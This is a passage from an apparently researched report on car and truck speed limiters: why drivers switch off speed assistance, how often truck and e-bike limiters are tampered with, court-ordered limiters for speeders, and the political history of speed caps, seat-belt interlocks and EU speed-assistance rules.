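Drivers complain about such mistakes. One woman told Which? that her Hyundai had given the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80. A man whom Day and colleagues interviewed said his car read the speed signs on the backs of lorries and slowed from 70 to 50 on its own. Some of the ISA users in that study had lost confidence in the system and turned it off for good.

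Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that errors like these are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". His tests measured accuracy, though, and did not track whether drivers switched the system off. When Which? asked people why they had disabled speed assist, most said they felt they didn't need it.

### Alarms, control and other traffic

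A correct warning can still be irritating. Before researchers switched on the limiters in the British trial, drivers exceeded the limit for 39.5% of their distance on 30 mph roads. An alarm set to sound at 31 mph would have sounded, correctly, for more than a third of that distance. Cox and colleagues suggest that people find a sound annoying when it seems more urgent than the situation, and few drivers consider going 33 mph in a 30 mph zone urgent.

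Irritation is by far the most common complaint in the Australian data. Of the drivers who had turned a feature off, 69% told AAMI it was annoying, distracting or too sensitive, while 13% said they did not trust it. In Germany, 53% of the truck drivers felt bothered or distracted by warnings, interventions and false alarms. Neither survey separates correct warnings from false ones, and both figures include other systems besides speed assistance.

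Day and colleagues interviewed 20 drivers with ISA and 20 similar drivers without it. Many thought ISA could feel restrictive or "naggy", and they also worried about control. Drivers in both groups said a machine would not understand weather, road conditions or hazards as well as a person. Some of those without ISA feared the override would respond too slowly if a lorry moved into their lane.

Experience seems to reduce some of these fears. Around a quarter of the drivers thought ISA might make people less skilled or less attentive, but none of the ISA users reported this. They often said they had more attention to spare for hazards because they no longer had to watch the speedometer. About half said they would look for the system in their next car. Those who had used it most were probably not typical, since people who dislike a feature may avoid it.

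Pressure from surrounding traffic is a different problem because it depends on what everyone else is driving. Some drivers expected a car slowing to the limit to anger the people behind it or cause a rear-end collision. The ISA users generally had no such trouble, but some felt pushed to go faster and used the override to keep up.

If this pressure matters, drivers should find speed assistance easier to live with as it spreads. Reagan and Cicchino's survey gives some support for that. Most respondents said they would want an audible speed warning if 60% to 80% of vehicles had one. A driver in the British interviews said he was happy with the technology if the rules were the same for everyone.

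### Wanting to speed

Some drivers turn ISA off even when it works as intended, because they sometimes want to exceed the limit. About a quarter of the drivers Day and colleagues interviewed defended their own speeding in certain conditions, such as on an empty road at night or where they thought the limit was too low. One Volvo driver said he didn't need assistance because he sped only when it was safe and would not speed in a town. At weekends he left the system off and enjoyed the drive.

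His answer shows how hard it is to interpret "I don't need it", the main reason people gave Which? for disabling speed assist. It could come from a careful driver who rarely speeds, someone who overestimates their skill, or someone who speeds on purpose and sees no problem with it. Many of the interviewees thought ISA would suit novices and habitual speeders better than themselves, but admitted that they sometimes went over the limit without noticing.

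Even drivers who liked ISA did not always use it for safety. Many users said avoiding a speeding penalty mattered to them at least as much. They tended to turn the system on where the limit varied or they did not know the road. People who use it this way want help avoiding accidental speeding but keep the option of speeding deliberately.

### Distrust, reactance or a preference for speed

Three reasons could explain why drivers switch off a system that would make them safer. The best known is that false alarms lead them to distrust it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called the neglect of useful automation "disuse" and attributed much of it to false alarms. Another is reactance, the tendency to resist threats to one's freedom, even if one would have chosen the same behaviour unprompted. The third is that some drivers want to go faster than the limit.

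If distrust is the main cause, drivers should abandon inaccurate systems and keep accurate ones, and there is decent evidence that they do. Day and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Warner and Åberg in which people stopped using ISA because of its errors. Cox and colleagues describe research on lane-keeping systems in which drivers more often kept the system on when it steered earlier and prevented more drifting.

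On 70 mph roads in the British trial, drivers who intended to speed overrode the limiter far more than the others did, which is what a preference for speed would predict. Distrust should instead affect careful drivers most, because someone who never exceeds the limit will hear a speed warning only when the system is wrong. For someone who speeds often, most warnings will be correct.

Drivers' use of speed assistance also varies between journeys and roads. Of Day and colleagues' 20 ISA users, 11 chose journey by journey whether to use it, and drivers in the British trial overrode the limiter about twice as much on 70 mph roads as on 30 mph ones. A driver who had lost trust in the system, or who resented it on principle, would presumably leave it off everywhere, so this variation suggests other reasons. It does not rule out distrust, because errors may be more common on some roads than others.

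Respondents to the Which? survey also gave different reasons for turning off different systems. Half of those who had turned off lane-keeping assist called it dangerous, annoying or distracting, which is a complaint about how it behaves. Those who had turned off speed assist usually said they didn't need it.

Reactance is easy to find in drivers' comments, but there is less evidence that it explains their behaviour. Most of the drivers Day and colleagues interviewed opposed compulsory use, and one warned that "rebellion kicks in" if nobody persuades people first. DVR also found that truck drivers may not use lane keeping if they feel patronised by it.

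Loss of freedom is probably not the main objection, because drivers do not seem to reject systems that take control more than systems that only warn. In 2016, IIHS researchers found that cars that could steer themselves back into the lane were 35% more likely to have the lane system on than cars that only gave a warning. The 2023 inspections showed the same pattern, although only 22 of those vehicles had a warning alone. Emergency braking takes control more abruptly than any speed limiter, yet only 5% of the German truck drivers switched it off. The figure in Which?'s survey was much higher, at 34%, but still lower than the figure for speed assist.

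On this evidence, wanting to drive faster probably explains most occasional switching off, while distrust of the system better explains why some drivers give up ISA permanently. No study here gave similar drivers the same system with different error rates and logged when they turned it off. Such an experiment would distinguish the two explanations much better than interviews can.

### Designs that keep the system on

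The most direct remedy is to have the system turn back on every time the car starts. Which? lists this among the European requirements. A driver who switches the system off after one bad experience then loses its protection for only that trip, unless they switch it off again the next day. The IIHS inspections cannot show how well this works, because they left out systems that turn back on this way. Drivers who dislike the system may also get into the habit of switching it off whenever they start the car.

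Making a system slightly harder to switch off seems to help keep it on. Cox and colleagues found that lane systems with an off switch in a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. Version 0.9 of the assistance protocol from the crash-test programme Euro NCAP (2024) requires the function to switch back on each time the car starts and forbids turning it off with a single push.

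Changing the type of warning may do more to keep speed assistance on than making it harder to switch off. In one large field study that Cox and colleagues describe, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one for lane warnings. The lane system in the car that offered this choice was on twice as much as the system in a car that could only beep. Gentle feedback through the accelerator pedal, like the vibration in the British trial cars, might have the same advantage for speed warnings, because it alerts the driver without alerting the passengers. However, the evidence on whether drivers leave such feedback on comes mostly from lane systems, and a driver who wants to speed has less reason to welcome any reminder.

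Another option is to let drivers go slightly over the limit before the system responds. In Reagan and Cicchino's survey, 80% of drivers would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. Cox and colleagues point to an NHTSA study in which alerts at 8 mph over still reduced the time drivers spent above that threshold and the time they spent more than 20 mph over.

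Cox and colleagues suggest setting the allowance as a percentage of the speed limit, because a fixed 10 mph that is generous on a motorway is dangerous on a residential street. With an allowance of 11%, a warning would come at about 28 mph in a 25 mph zone and 78 mph in a 70 mph zone. The car could also wait ten seconds before sounding the warning, or flash a symbol first and use sound only if the driver does not slow down.

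Better instruction would take little effort by comparison. About 32% of the German truck drivers had received no introduction to their assistance systems, and 45% had learned about them informally from colleagues. Some of the British interviewees were unsure whether they were using ISA correctly, and a few had not used it because it seemed too complicated.

None of this helps much if the displayed limit is wrong, and safety ratings now put some pressure on manufacturers to get it right. In 2026, Euro NCAP began checking speed-limit information on real roads. According to Autocar, the new road tests cover around 1,200 miles in at least three countries, up from 60 miles before. Euro NCAP had previously rated the speed assistance in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series "adequate". The Australasian programme, ANCAP, goes further by penalising cars whose safety features are overzealous or annoying,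 according to caradvice99.

These ratings have to balance two conflicting aims. Al-Ani told Which? that a car that intervenes sooner is easier to insure but more annoying to drive, as quoted in Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*. The Chinese carmaker Leapmotor had a five-star ANCAP rating for its C10 but still had to make some of its assistance features less sensitive after customers and journalists complained.

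A less sensitive system can be safer if enough people leave it on. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that audible speed warnings would prevent about 5% of fatal crashes if widely used. If only 14% of drivers keep the sound on, and those drivers are typical, the benefit falls to about 0.7%. A milder warning that prevented 3% when on would do better if a quarter of drivers used it. Fixing errors and softening alarms should win back drivers who switched the system off for those reasons, but the Volvo driver who wants to enjoy his weekends would switch off even a perfect system.

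## Speed caps that drivers may not switch off

A law can require a speed cap and forbid anyone to remove it. Truck drivers in the European Union have worked under such a rule for about three decades, and those in the Canadian province of Ontario since 2009. European law also caps the speed at which an electric bicycle's motor may help the rider, but riders have been much less willing to accept that cap. In 2026, American judges began ordering speed limiters for convicted speeders.

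### The rules for trucks

Trucks need powerful engines to climb hills, and those engines can take them to excessive speeds on level roads (European Commission, 2025). *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992) required governors that capped trucks over 12 tonnes at 90 km/h and buses over 10 tonnes at 100 km/h. A 2002 amendment extended the requirement to smaller buses and to trucks down to 3.5 tonnes.

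Ontario caps trucks at 105 km/h if they are rated at about 11.8 tonnes or more and were built since 1995. Quebec introduced the same limit on the same day. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual fine at 390 Canadian dollars, though it can reach 20,000. A truck with a working limiter can still pick up speed downhill, so it must reach 115 km/h before officers may assume that its limiter is not set properly.

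### How often people alter truck limiters

Roadside inspectors in Europe rarely find an altered limiter. *Consideration of the role of speed limiters in light commercial vehicle CO2* (Delhaye, Van Essen and colleagues, 2016) reports results from Poland and the Netherlands. The table shows the combined totals from the separate inspections.

| Inspections | Vehicles checked | Limiter fraud found | Share |
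|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, heavy vehicles, 2008–2011 | 31,675 | 129 | 0.4% |
| Netherlands, trucks, 2006–2007 | 1,310 | 12 | 0.9% |
| Netherlands, coaches, 2005–2007 | 647 | 21 | 3.2% |
| Netherlands, heavy vehicles, 2014 | 11,375 | About a dozen | 0.1% |

Coaches broke the speed limit more often than trucks in Britain too. About 1% of articulated lorries on British motorways exceeded their 60 mph limit, while 10–20% of buses and coaches exceeded their 70 mph limit. That limit is well above the 62 mph at which the European rules set a bus's governor. Delhaye and colleagues found no explanation for the difference between lorries and coaches.

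These rates count only detected cases, and a visual check can miss an altered limiter, so the true rates are probably higher. Older estimates were far higher. Transport Canada's *Learning from Others*, a review of three countries that had required limiters for over ten years, gives an estimate of 10–30% for heavy vehicles in Australia. British and Swedish officials told the same researchers that tampering was a problem but had no statistics on it. Some of the gap may be real progress, since *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012) says that the older mechanical limiters were easy to defeat and that electronic ones have eased the problem.

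Ontario's experience suggests that some drivers still get around electronic limiters. From August 2014 to August 2015, officers stopped 496 speeding trucks from Ontario and Quebec and tried to read their limiter settings. In 239 of them, or 48%, the limiter was set to the legal 105 km/h, although the truck had been going faster. Another 23% were set above 105, 28% gave no reading, and six drivers refused the check.

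Of the 239 drivers, 208 were doing less than 115 km/h, and the province accepts in its own rule that a properly limited truck can do that on a slope. Plonka and colleagues therefore go too far in treating all 239 as having deliberately falsified the setting, though the other 31 are much harder to explain innocently. The sample includes only trucks that officers had caught speeding, so the 48% is not a tampering rate for Ontario's trucks in general.

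A separate survey gives a better idea of ordinary behaviour. In the winter of 2015–16, officers measured the speeds of 1,139 trucks on Ontario's main highways. About 80% were doing 105 km/h or less, and the most common speed was exactly 105. They also measured 47 large buses, which were not required to have limiters, and 92% were going faster than 105. The bus sample is tiny, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the cap was holding most trucks back.

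### What the limiters did to crashes

The effect of Europe's limiters is surprisingly hard to see in crash records. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013) tracked the number of fatal crashes involving trucks or buses per kilometre driven. The risk fell steadily from 1995, with no visible break when the lighter vehicles got limiters in the mid-2000s. But this was a weak test, because the records began too late to capture the original rule and covered all roads. Only about 13% of these fatal crashes happened on motorways, where a 90 km/h cap matters most.

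The researchers therefore used a model. They assumed that in countries with a 90 km/h limit for trucks, the average truck would do 90 km/h on the motorway without a governor and 87 with one. Fatal crashes change by a much larger percentage than speed does, so this 3% cut in speed meant an estimated 11% fewer fatal crashes. In countries where the limit for trucks was already 80 km/h, the estimated reduction in fatal crashes was only 4%. Across the EU, the estimate was 9% fewer fatal motorway crashes involving heavy vehicles, or about 50 lives saved a year.

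That estimate depends heavily on how fast trucks would go without governors, which nobody can observe now that all of them have one. When the researchers assumed that trucks without governors would go 5 km/h faster, the estimated reduction rose from 9% to 21%.

Hanowski and colleagues had a better comparison group, because American law does not require limiters and only some companies use them. They analysed 15,866 crashes from 20 fleets between 2007 and 2009. Reviewers who did not know which fleets had limiters picked out the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe, such as a truck running into the back of another vehicle on a fast highway. Fleets with limiters had 1.6 of these crashes per 100 trucks a year, compared with 2.9 for fleets without. In a statistical model, the rate without limiters was 1.94 times the rate with them (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.49).

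The total crash rate did not differ significantly between the two groups. Hanowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the limiters caused the difference in relevant crashes, since a company with a better safety culture should have fewer crashes of every kind. But the researchers lacked mileage figures and counted only highway crashes as relevant. If the fleets with limiters drove more in towns, they would have had fewer highway crashes and plenty of minor ones even without the limiters.

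Ontario's evaluation comes closest of these studies to testing a legal requirement. Among drivers whom police judged at fault in a collision on a 100 km/h road, Plonka and colleagues measured the share at fault for speeding. They compared this share in 2006–2008 and 2010–2012, using drivers of all other vehicles as a comparison group.

| Drivers at fault on 100 km/h roads | 2006–2008 | 2010–2012 |
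|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers at fault for speeding | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) |
| Other drivers at fault for speeding | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) |

The share fell by about 73% among truck drivers and 30% among the others, a statistically significant difference. The absolute numbers are small, however. If the truck drivers' share had fallen only as much as everyone else's, about 28 of them would have been at fault for speeding in the later three-year period instead of 11. The benefit may be larger than this, because a lower speed also makes crashes with other causes less severe, and the study did not measure severity.

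The limiters may not account for all of the improvement. On 80 km/h roads, where a truck can exceed the limit by 25 km/h before its governor intervenes, the share of truck drivers at fault for speeding fell from 1.37% to 0.56%, while the share of other drivers barely changed. Something else, perhaps the recession or stricter company policies, may also have been slowing trucks down.

The evidence supports a modest benefit from speed limiters. British officials credit them with part of a 26% fall in heavy trucks' crash involvement between 1993 and 2005, but acknowledge that other factors may have contributed.

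### Slow trucks in faster traffic

Truckers' main safety objection is that cars come up behind a capped truck faster and its driver cannot accelerate out of trouble. Officers charged Gene Michaud, an Ontario trucker, in 2009 because his limiter allowed 109.4 km/h. He raised this objection in court with the backing of an American truckers' group, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA). A justice of the peace agreed in 2012 that the law endangered him and acquitted him. A higher court reversed the decision the next year, and the challenge finally failed in 2016.

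The collision records support the province's position. Before the law, 10.0% of the trucks in collisions on 100 km/h roads were struck from behind, compared with 10.5% afterwards. Among other vehicles, the share rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, so trucks did no worse than the rest of the traffic. Plonka and colleagues could not tell whether car drivers took more risks to pass slow trucks.

Overtaking between trucks is a better-documented nuisance. When every truck has nearly the same top speed, passing takes a long time. A truck doing 90 km/h needs a minute and a half to gain 50 metres on one doing 88, and it blocks the lane for more than two kilometres. British and Swedish officials told Transport Canada that this was causing queues on divided highways. Britain responded by banning speed-limited trucks from the outside lane on roads with three or more lanes in each direction.

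Drivers might also make up lost time by speeding where the cap has no effect. In a 2007 OOIDA survey that Delhaye and colleagues describe, more than 80% of company drivers admitted to exceeding the speed limit where it was lower than their limiter's setting. OOIDA opposes limiters, and the survey does not show whether these drivers sped less before they had them. Ontario's figures for 80 km/h roads give no sign that drivers there sped more after getting limiters.

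Haulage companies can avoid the cap by switching to vans, which need no governor. The number of vans in 15 western European countries grew by 30% between 2006 and 2011, while the number of trucks over 16 tonnes fell by 10%. Companies appear to have replaced some trucks with vans, but Delhaye and colleagues could not link this to governors. Van drivers also cost less and face lighter licensing rules, and online shopping was increasing demand for vans.

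### Electric bicycles and mopeds

In the Netherlands, the struggle over altered vehicles is now mainly about the fatbike, an electric bicycle with thick tyres that is popular with teenagers. Its motor may assist the rider only up to 25 km/h, and many riders want to go faster. NL Times' *82% of Dutch worry about souped-up fatbikes* (2026) reports a poll in which two-thirds of people also wanted a minimum age for riding any e-bike.

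Nobody knows what share of fatbikes riders have altered. According to a motion in the Dutch parliament by Bikkers (2026), *Motie van het lid Bikkers c.s*, officials often record fatbike offences and seizures under broader categories, which hides the size of the problem. A count of fines would not show the share either. In *Vragen van het lid Veltman (VVD)*, Veltman (2025) asked the transport minister about police reports that officers could not fine the riders of most altered fatbikes because the bikes complied with the rules again by the time of the check.

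The authorities have bought 250 new test stands for measuring fatbikes' speed since 2024, but questions in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026), point to a fall in the number of fines. *Motie van de leden Diederik van Dijk en Stoffer* (2026) argues that an unclear legal definition of a pedal-assisted bicycle hampers the police, and calls for e-bikes to be built so that no setting allows assistance above 25 km/h. This would shift enforcement from thousands of riders to a much smaller number of makers and importers, although NL Times' *Authorities admit they are struggling to enforce rules on fatbikes* (2025) indicates that the authorities have little control over illegal imports and sales either.

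It is also hard to tell how much of the harm comes from altered bikes. *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), in a passage on young people's e-bike accidents, describes a sixfold rise in brain injuries between 2020 and 2024. The letter names altered bikes as an extra risk, but far more teenagers were riding e-bikes by 2024, so injuries would have risen even if every bike had been legal.

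### Why truck drivers mostly leave the cap alone

The difference starts with who owns the vehicle. Most truck drivers work for a company that owns the truck, and the company often likes the cap because it saves fuel and prevents crashes. Delhaye and colleagues interviewed firms that reprogram engines and found that haulage companies were more likely to ask for a lower top speed, usually about 85 km/h, than to ask for a limiter to be removed. A driver who tampers with the company's truck usually loses the job, whereas a fatbike rider often owns the bike and has no employer to fire them.

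Trucks also undergo a technical inspection, generally once a year, as well as roadside checks, and an altered truck is easy to spot because it overtakes all the others. A bicycle has no annual test, and an officer cannot easily see whether the last 10 km/h come from the rider's pedalling or the motor. Delhaye and colleagues expected the same difficulty with vans if limiters were optional, since a fast van with an altered limiter would look like any van without one.

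The penalties also differ. Tampering with a truck's limiter and its tachograph, which records speed and driving hours, carries a €4,400 fine in the Netherlands. An e-bike rider who is caught gets a smaller fine and a warning, and generally risks losing the bike only after a second offence within two years.

Finally, the rider gains more speed than the trucker. Going from 25 to 40 km/h makes a bicycle 60% faster and cuts a 10 km ride from 24 minutes to 15. A truck that does 100 km/h instead of 90 is only 11% faster, saves 20 minutes on a 300 km trip, and burns more fuel. Some truckers still tamper, and Transport Canada reports that they do it to gain a competitive advantage, which matters most to drivers paid by the load.

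Mopeds are more like fatbikes on most of these points, because a private owner benefits from any extra speed and rarely meets an inspector.

These differences tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Owner-operators, truckers who drive their own vehicles, could help separate them because they face the same inspections as company drivers but have no boss. OOIDA says they typically do not use limiters where limiters are optional. Ontario's officers did not record who owned the trucks they stopped, so their figures cannot show whether owner-operators also tamper more where limiters are compulsory.

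Dutch inspectors' results from 2014 suggest that inspections and fines are not enough to prevent fraud when the gain is large. They found tachograph fraud in 18% of the heavy vehicles they checked and limiter fraud in about 0.1%. The same inspectors checked the same vehicles for both, but a false tachograph record can hide hours of illegal driving, which is worth far more to a haulier than an extra 10 km/h.

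### Limiters for convicted speeders

Courts have started to impose speed caps on drivers convicted of extreme speeding. Virginia launched the first statewide programme in the United States on 1 July 2026. According to Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?*, judges can order intelligent speed assistance (ISA) instead of suspending a driver's licence for offences such as driving at over 100 mph. The device stops the car from accelerating beyond the local limit but cannot apply the brakes.

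Hurd (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* that an override lets the driver exceed the limit by only 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time the car is started. This makes the system close to mandatory ISA. The order covers every car the offender has permission to drive, and tampering can lead to jail. About 100 drivers had the device by early November, and one was already in trouble for interfering with it. Hurd does not say whether the state or the offender pays.

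The other programmes are at different stages:

| Place | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington, DC | Passed its law in 2024 and launched the programme in 2025 |
| Virginia | Courts have been able to order devices since July |
| Illinois | Governor signed the law in June; it requires a device after two offences in a year |
| Washington State | Law passed, but it takes effect only in 2029 |

Illinois has adopted a plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers, Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. Georgia, Maryland, New Mexico and New York City are also preparing programmes, and ten more states considered bills in 2026. Campaigners in Britain want a similar requirement, according to Jervis in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars*. Police there caught more than 270,000 people in a year driving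 over 40 mph in 30 mph zones.

Drivers in Virginia have already run into false positives, because some devices have placed the car on the wrong road, such as a 35 mph street beside a 65 mph highway. The override helps little in that case because it was designed for merging and emergencies, and would let the driver do 40 mph for half a minute among traffic going 25 mph faster. An override this restricted works only if the map and the positioning are very reliable, and Thatcham's road tests of ordinary cars found frequent errors when the speed limit changed.

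No outcome data exist yet. Washington, DC, had released none by July 2026, and Virginia's programme is only a few months old. The British trial gives some reason for optimism because the fastest driving fell most, but it excluded people with serious driving convictions. Speeding also returned as soon as the cap was removed, so a court order may protect other road users only while it lasts.

The main argument for these devices is that the alternative, suspending licences, works poorly. Many people with suspended licences keep driving, with nothing to limit their speed. Offenders who can choose between a limiter and a licence that covers only their commute tend to choose the limiter, and those who accept it have less reason to drive illegally. Someone determined to speed could still borrow a friend's car, but a suspended driver could do the same.

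## How law and lobbying shaped speed caps

Few voters object when a judge orders a speed limiter for someone convicted of driving at 100 mph. Requiring a cap on everyone's vehicle is much harder, because the people it restrains can vote, complain to their representatives and buy a different car, and the companies that sell to them can campaign against it. In five disputes since 1923, this pressure determined whether a cap became law and how effective it could be.

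### Cincinnati's vote on governors

American cities first tried to slow cars with speed limits, which were often as low as 10 mph and almost impossible to enforce. Some residents therefore wanted cars fitted with governors, and *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) quotes newspaper readers who wanted them set at 15 or 20 mph. In a survey of police chiefs published in 1926, 318 favoured requiring governors and 161 opposed it, and the top speed they suggested averaged about 35 mph.

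In Cincinnati, a citizens' committee proposed an ordinance requiring every car driven in the city to have a governor set at 25 mph. Police would seal the governor, and tampering with it would be an offence, as Norton explains in an interview with Dukes in *The Modern Moloch*. About 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for the plan, which went to a vote in November 1923.

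Car dealers and motor clubs organised against the ordinance. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* also lists the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council among the opponents. Estate agents predicted that property values would fall, and insurers predicted higher premiums. Full-page advertisements warned that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city", since no visitor could drive in without a governor. The opposition raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors. One manufacturer, who had once hit a four-year-old boy with his car, gave the supporters all of their $1,392.66.

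The ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. The petitions had carried three times as many signatures as the ordinance received votes, though Norton told Dukes that he could not swear all the signatures were real. If they all were, about 28,000 or more signers either stayed at home or changed their minds. Even if only two-thirds were real, about 14,000 or more did so, which suggests that many people can support a cap without feeling strongly about it. The opponents' few thousand dollars of advertising probably helped them, but it is unlikely to have produced a margin of more than six to one by itself.

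Some of the objections were also sound. Opponents pointed out that a governor does nothing when a driver shifts into neutral and coasts downhill. A governor set for city streets would have held a Cincinnati resident's car to 25 mph on an empty country road, because 1923 technology could not distinguish city streets from country roads.

Norton argues that the vote frightened the industry into changing how Americans thought about traffic deaths. The Cincinnati Enquirer, which earned a lot from car dealers' advertisements, had blamed accidents on "men, not machines". Pedestrians could be blamed for recklessness too, and motor clubs spent the following years popularising the word "jaywalker". Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that the clubs also presented restrictions on cars as an attack on liberty. Many city residents had argued the opposite, that fast drivers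 were taking away everyone else's freedom to use the street. A speed cap restricts one group's freedom partly to protect another's, so an appeal to liberty alone does not settle whether to impose one.

### The car that would not start

Half a century later, American regulators did impose a limit on ordinary drivers, the seat-belt interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

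Regulators introduced the seat-belt interlock as a stopgap. NHTSA wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags, but the technology was not ready. In 1972 it let manufacturers instead fit a light and buzzer that ran for a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers defeated the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or fastening it permanently behind them. NHTSA then required interlocks on all cars without automatic protection, starting on 15 August 1973, in time for the 1974 models.

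The seat belt interlock worked at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a survey in six urban areas in which 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with only the buzzer. A study in 19 cities found a bigger gap, 67% to 28%. But the gain shrank over time as drivers disconnected the device or found ways around it.

Drivers had good reasons to dislike the interlock. The belts were clumsy and uncomfortable, the seat sensors were unreliable, and the car would not idle for an unbelted driver. NHTSA had also done very little testing, and the only study it had funded beforehand, in rental cars, found that 56% of drivers with an interlock wore belts, not significantly more than the 49–51% with a buzzer. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, so NHTSA had some warning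 of what would happen.

Angry drivers complained to Congress, and Louis Wyman, a Republican from New Hampshire, introduced a ban on requiring interlocks. The House passed it overwhelmingly, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974). President Gerald Ford signed the final law on 27 October 1974, just over 14 months after the requirement took effect. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School Bus Safety Amendments* (1974), he still urged Americans to buckle up.

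*Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), the White House's file on the bill, shows that besides removing the interlock, the law limited the buzzer to the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key and let Congress block any future airbag requirement. It also banned dealers and garages from removing required safety equipment, but made an exception for interlocks and belt buzzers, so mechanics could legally disconnect the interlocks in cars already on the road. The Department of Transportation accepted these terms as the best compromise it could get.

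Car companies may have influenced both the rule and its repeal. Mother Jones (1977) reported that the interlock pushed airbags off the agenda, which suited manufacturers, and that some congressional staff believed the Ford Motor Company had written Wyman's amendment. The magazine was hostile to Ford and did not name the staff, so its report is weak evidence. The public anger was real whether or not manufacturers were involved.

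The backlash lasted much longer than the interlock. The reminder that replaced the interlock lit up and sounded for four to eight seconds. In a 1976 test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those without one. Yet three decades later, the Transportation Research Board found that the law still prevented NHTSA from requiring anything stronger and that manufacturers remained wary of fitting stronger systems voluntarily. Congress relaxed the limit on buzzers in 2012, but regulators still cannot require an interlock.

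State laws requiring seat belt use, and police campaigns to enforce them, later helped raise belt use from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in 2002. The public came to accept this legal requirement after rejecting a machine that enforced the same behaviour. But by then belts were more comfortable and their benefits better known, so the two policies were not introduced under the same conditions.

### How a beep came to satisfy the European rule

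In May 2018, the European Commission proposed to require ISA in new vehicles. The carmakers' association, ACEA, objected. Safety groups, cyclists, traffic police and researchers who opposed ACEA described its objections in a letter, ETSC's *ACEA’s attempts to weaken the European Commission’s proposals* (2018). According to the letter, ACEA considered cameras and digital maps too unreliable and wanted to wait until roadside equipment could transmit speed limits to cars. It also worried that manufacturers would be liable when the system went wrong.

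In their letter, the signatories replied that most of ACEA's members already sold cars with ISA. A German motoring club had found Ford's version accurate 90% of the time, and drivers could override any mistakes. They expected the proposed system to cut road deaths by 21%. That estimate came from Oliver Carsten, who signed the letter and was first author on the British trial's reports.

Other groups shared carmakers' doubts about the technology. Bil Sweden, which represents the Swedish motor industry, argued that customers would not accept so many false warnings and proposed simply displaying the speed limit instead. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, saw a safety case for ISA, but its *Policy Position on the General Safety Regulation* also noted that the system depended on up-to-date maps. Thatcham's road tests in 2026 suggest that these concerns were reasonable.

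The final law, Regulation 2019/2144, required ISA but allowed a weaker version. A car could alert the driver through the accelerator or some other "dedicated, appropriate and effective feedback". The Commission then had to write technical rules defining what counted as such feedback. Its 2020 draft permitted a "cascaded acoustic warning", in which a symbol flashes and a sound follows if the driver does not slow down.

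In a letter to ministers, ETSC (2020) and allied safety groups objected that no research supported such a system and that drivers would probably turn it off. They wanted to allow only a pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot or a system that limits engine power. According to the letter, officials from France, Germany, Italy and Sweden supported the draft, and Germany and Sweden suggested allowing an even weaker option that only displayed the limit. The British research laboratory TRL had estimated that fitting such displays instead of ISA would mean 1,300 more deaths a year across the EU.

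ETSC had three pieces of evidence against sound alerts. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, 30 people tried five kinds of feedback and rated their satisfaction, apparently on a scale from −2 to 2. Sound scored −0.78 and a vibrating pedal −0.80. The pedal that pushes back scored −0.08, and speed control alone was the only option with a positive score, at 0.23. ACEA's own survey found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system with sound. The navigation company TomTom studied more than 100,000 drivers' use of the speed warning in its phone app. Although the warning was off by default, 79% turned it on, and 30% of those later turned it off again.

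Of the two figures, 90% and 30%, TomTom's is probably the better guide to behaviour because it records what people did, while ACEA's was a prediction. But TomTom's users had chosen to turn the warning on, and ETSC notes that the app's sound was much less intrusive than the one in the draft. Neither figure comes from the cascaded warning, which nobody had tested.

The Commission kept the sound option. In the memorandum accompanying the text in the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.6.2021* (2021), it explained that manufacturers needed a choice because some kinds of feedback do not suit every engine or gearbox. Sound gets drivers to react but annoys them, and the Commission hoped to solve this by flashing a symbol first and keeping the sound short. It rejected the display on its own, which it estimated to be 20% less effective because drivers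 miss it. It called the four permitted options equally safe and effective, but acknowledged that no conclusive evidence showed which would work best on real roads. Carmakers and the governments that favoured weaker rules thus got an option that looked inexpensive and does not control the car's speed, though not the even weaker one that some of them had wanted.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets each manufacturer choose one of these:

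| Feedback | What happens above the limit | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing symbol, then sound | The symbol flashes within 1.5 seconds, and the sound follows after 3 to 6 seconds | The sound lasts 5 seconds at most |
| Flashing symbol, then pedal warning | The same delays, but the pedal vibrates or stiffens | The pedal warning lasts 12 seconds at most |
| Pedal that pushes back | The pedal stiffens within 1.5 seconds | After 20 seconds at most |
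| Speed control | The car tries to hold itself at or below the limit | The driver can override it |

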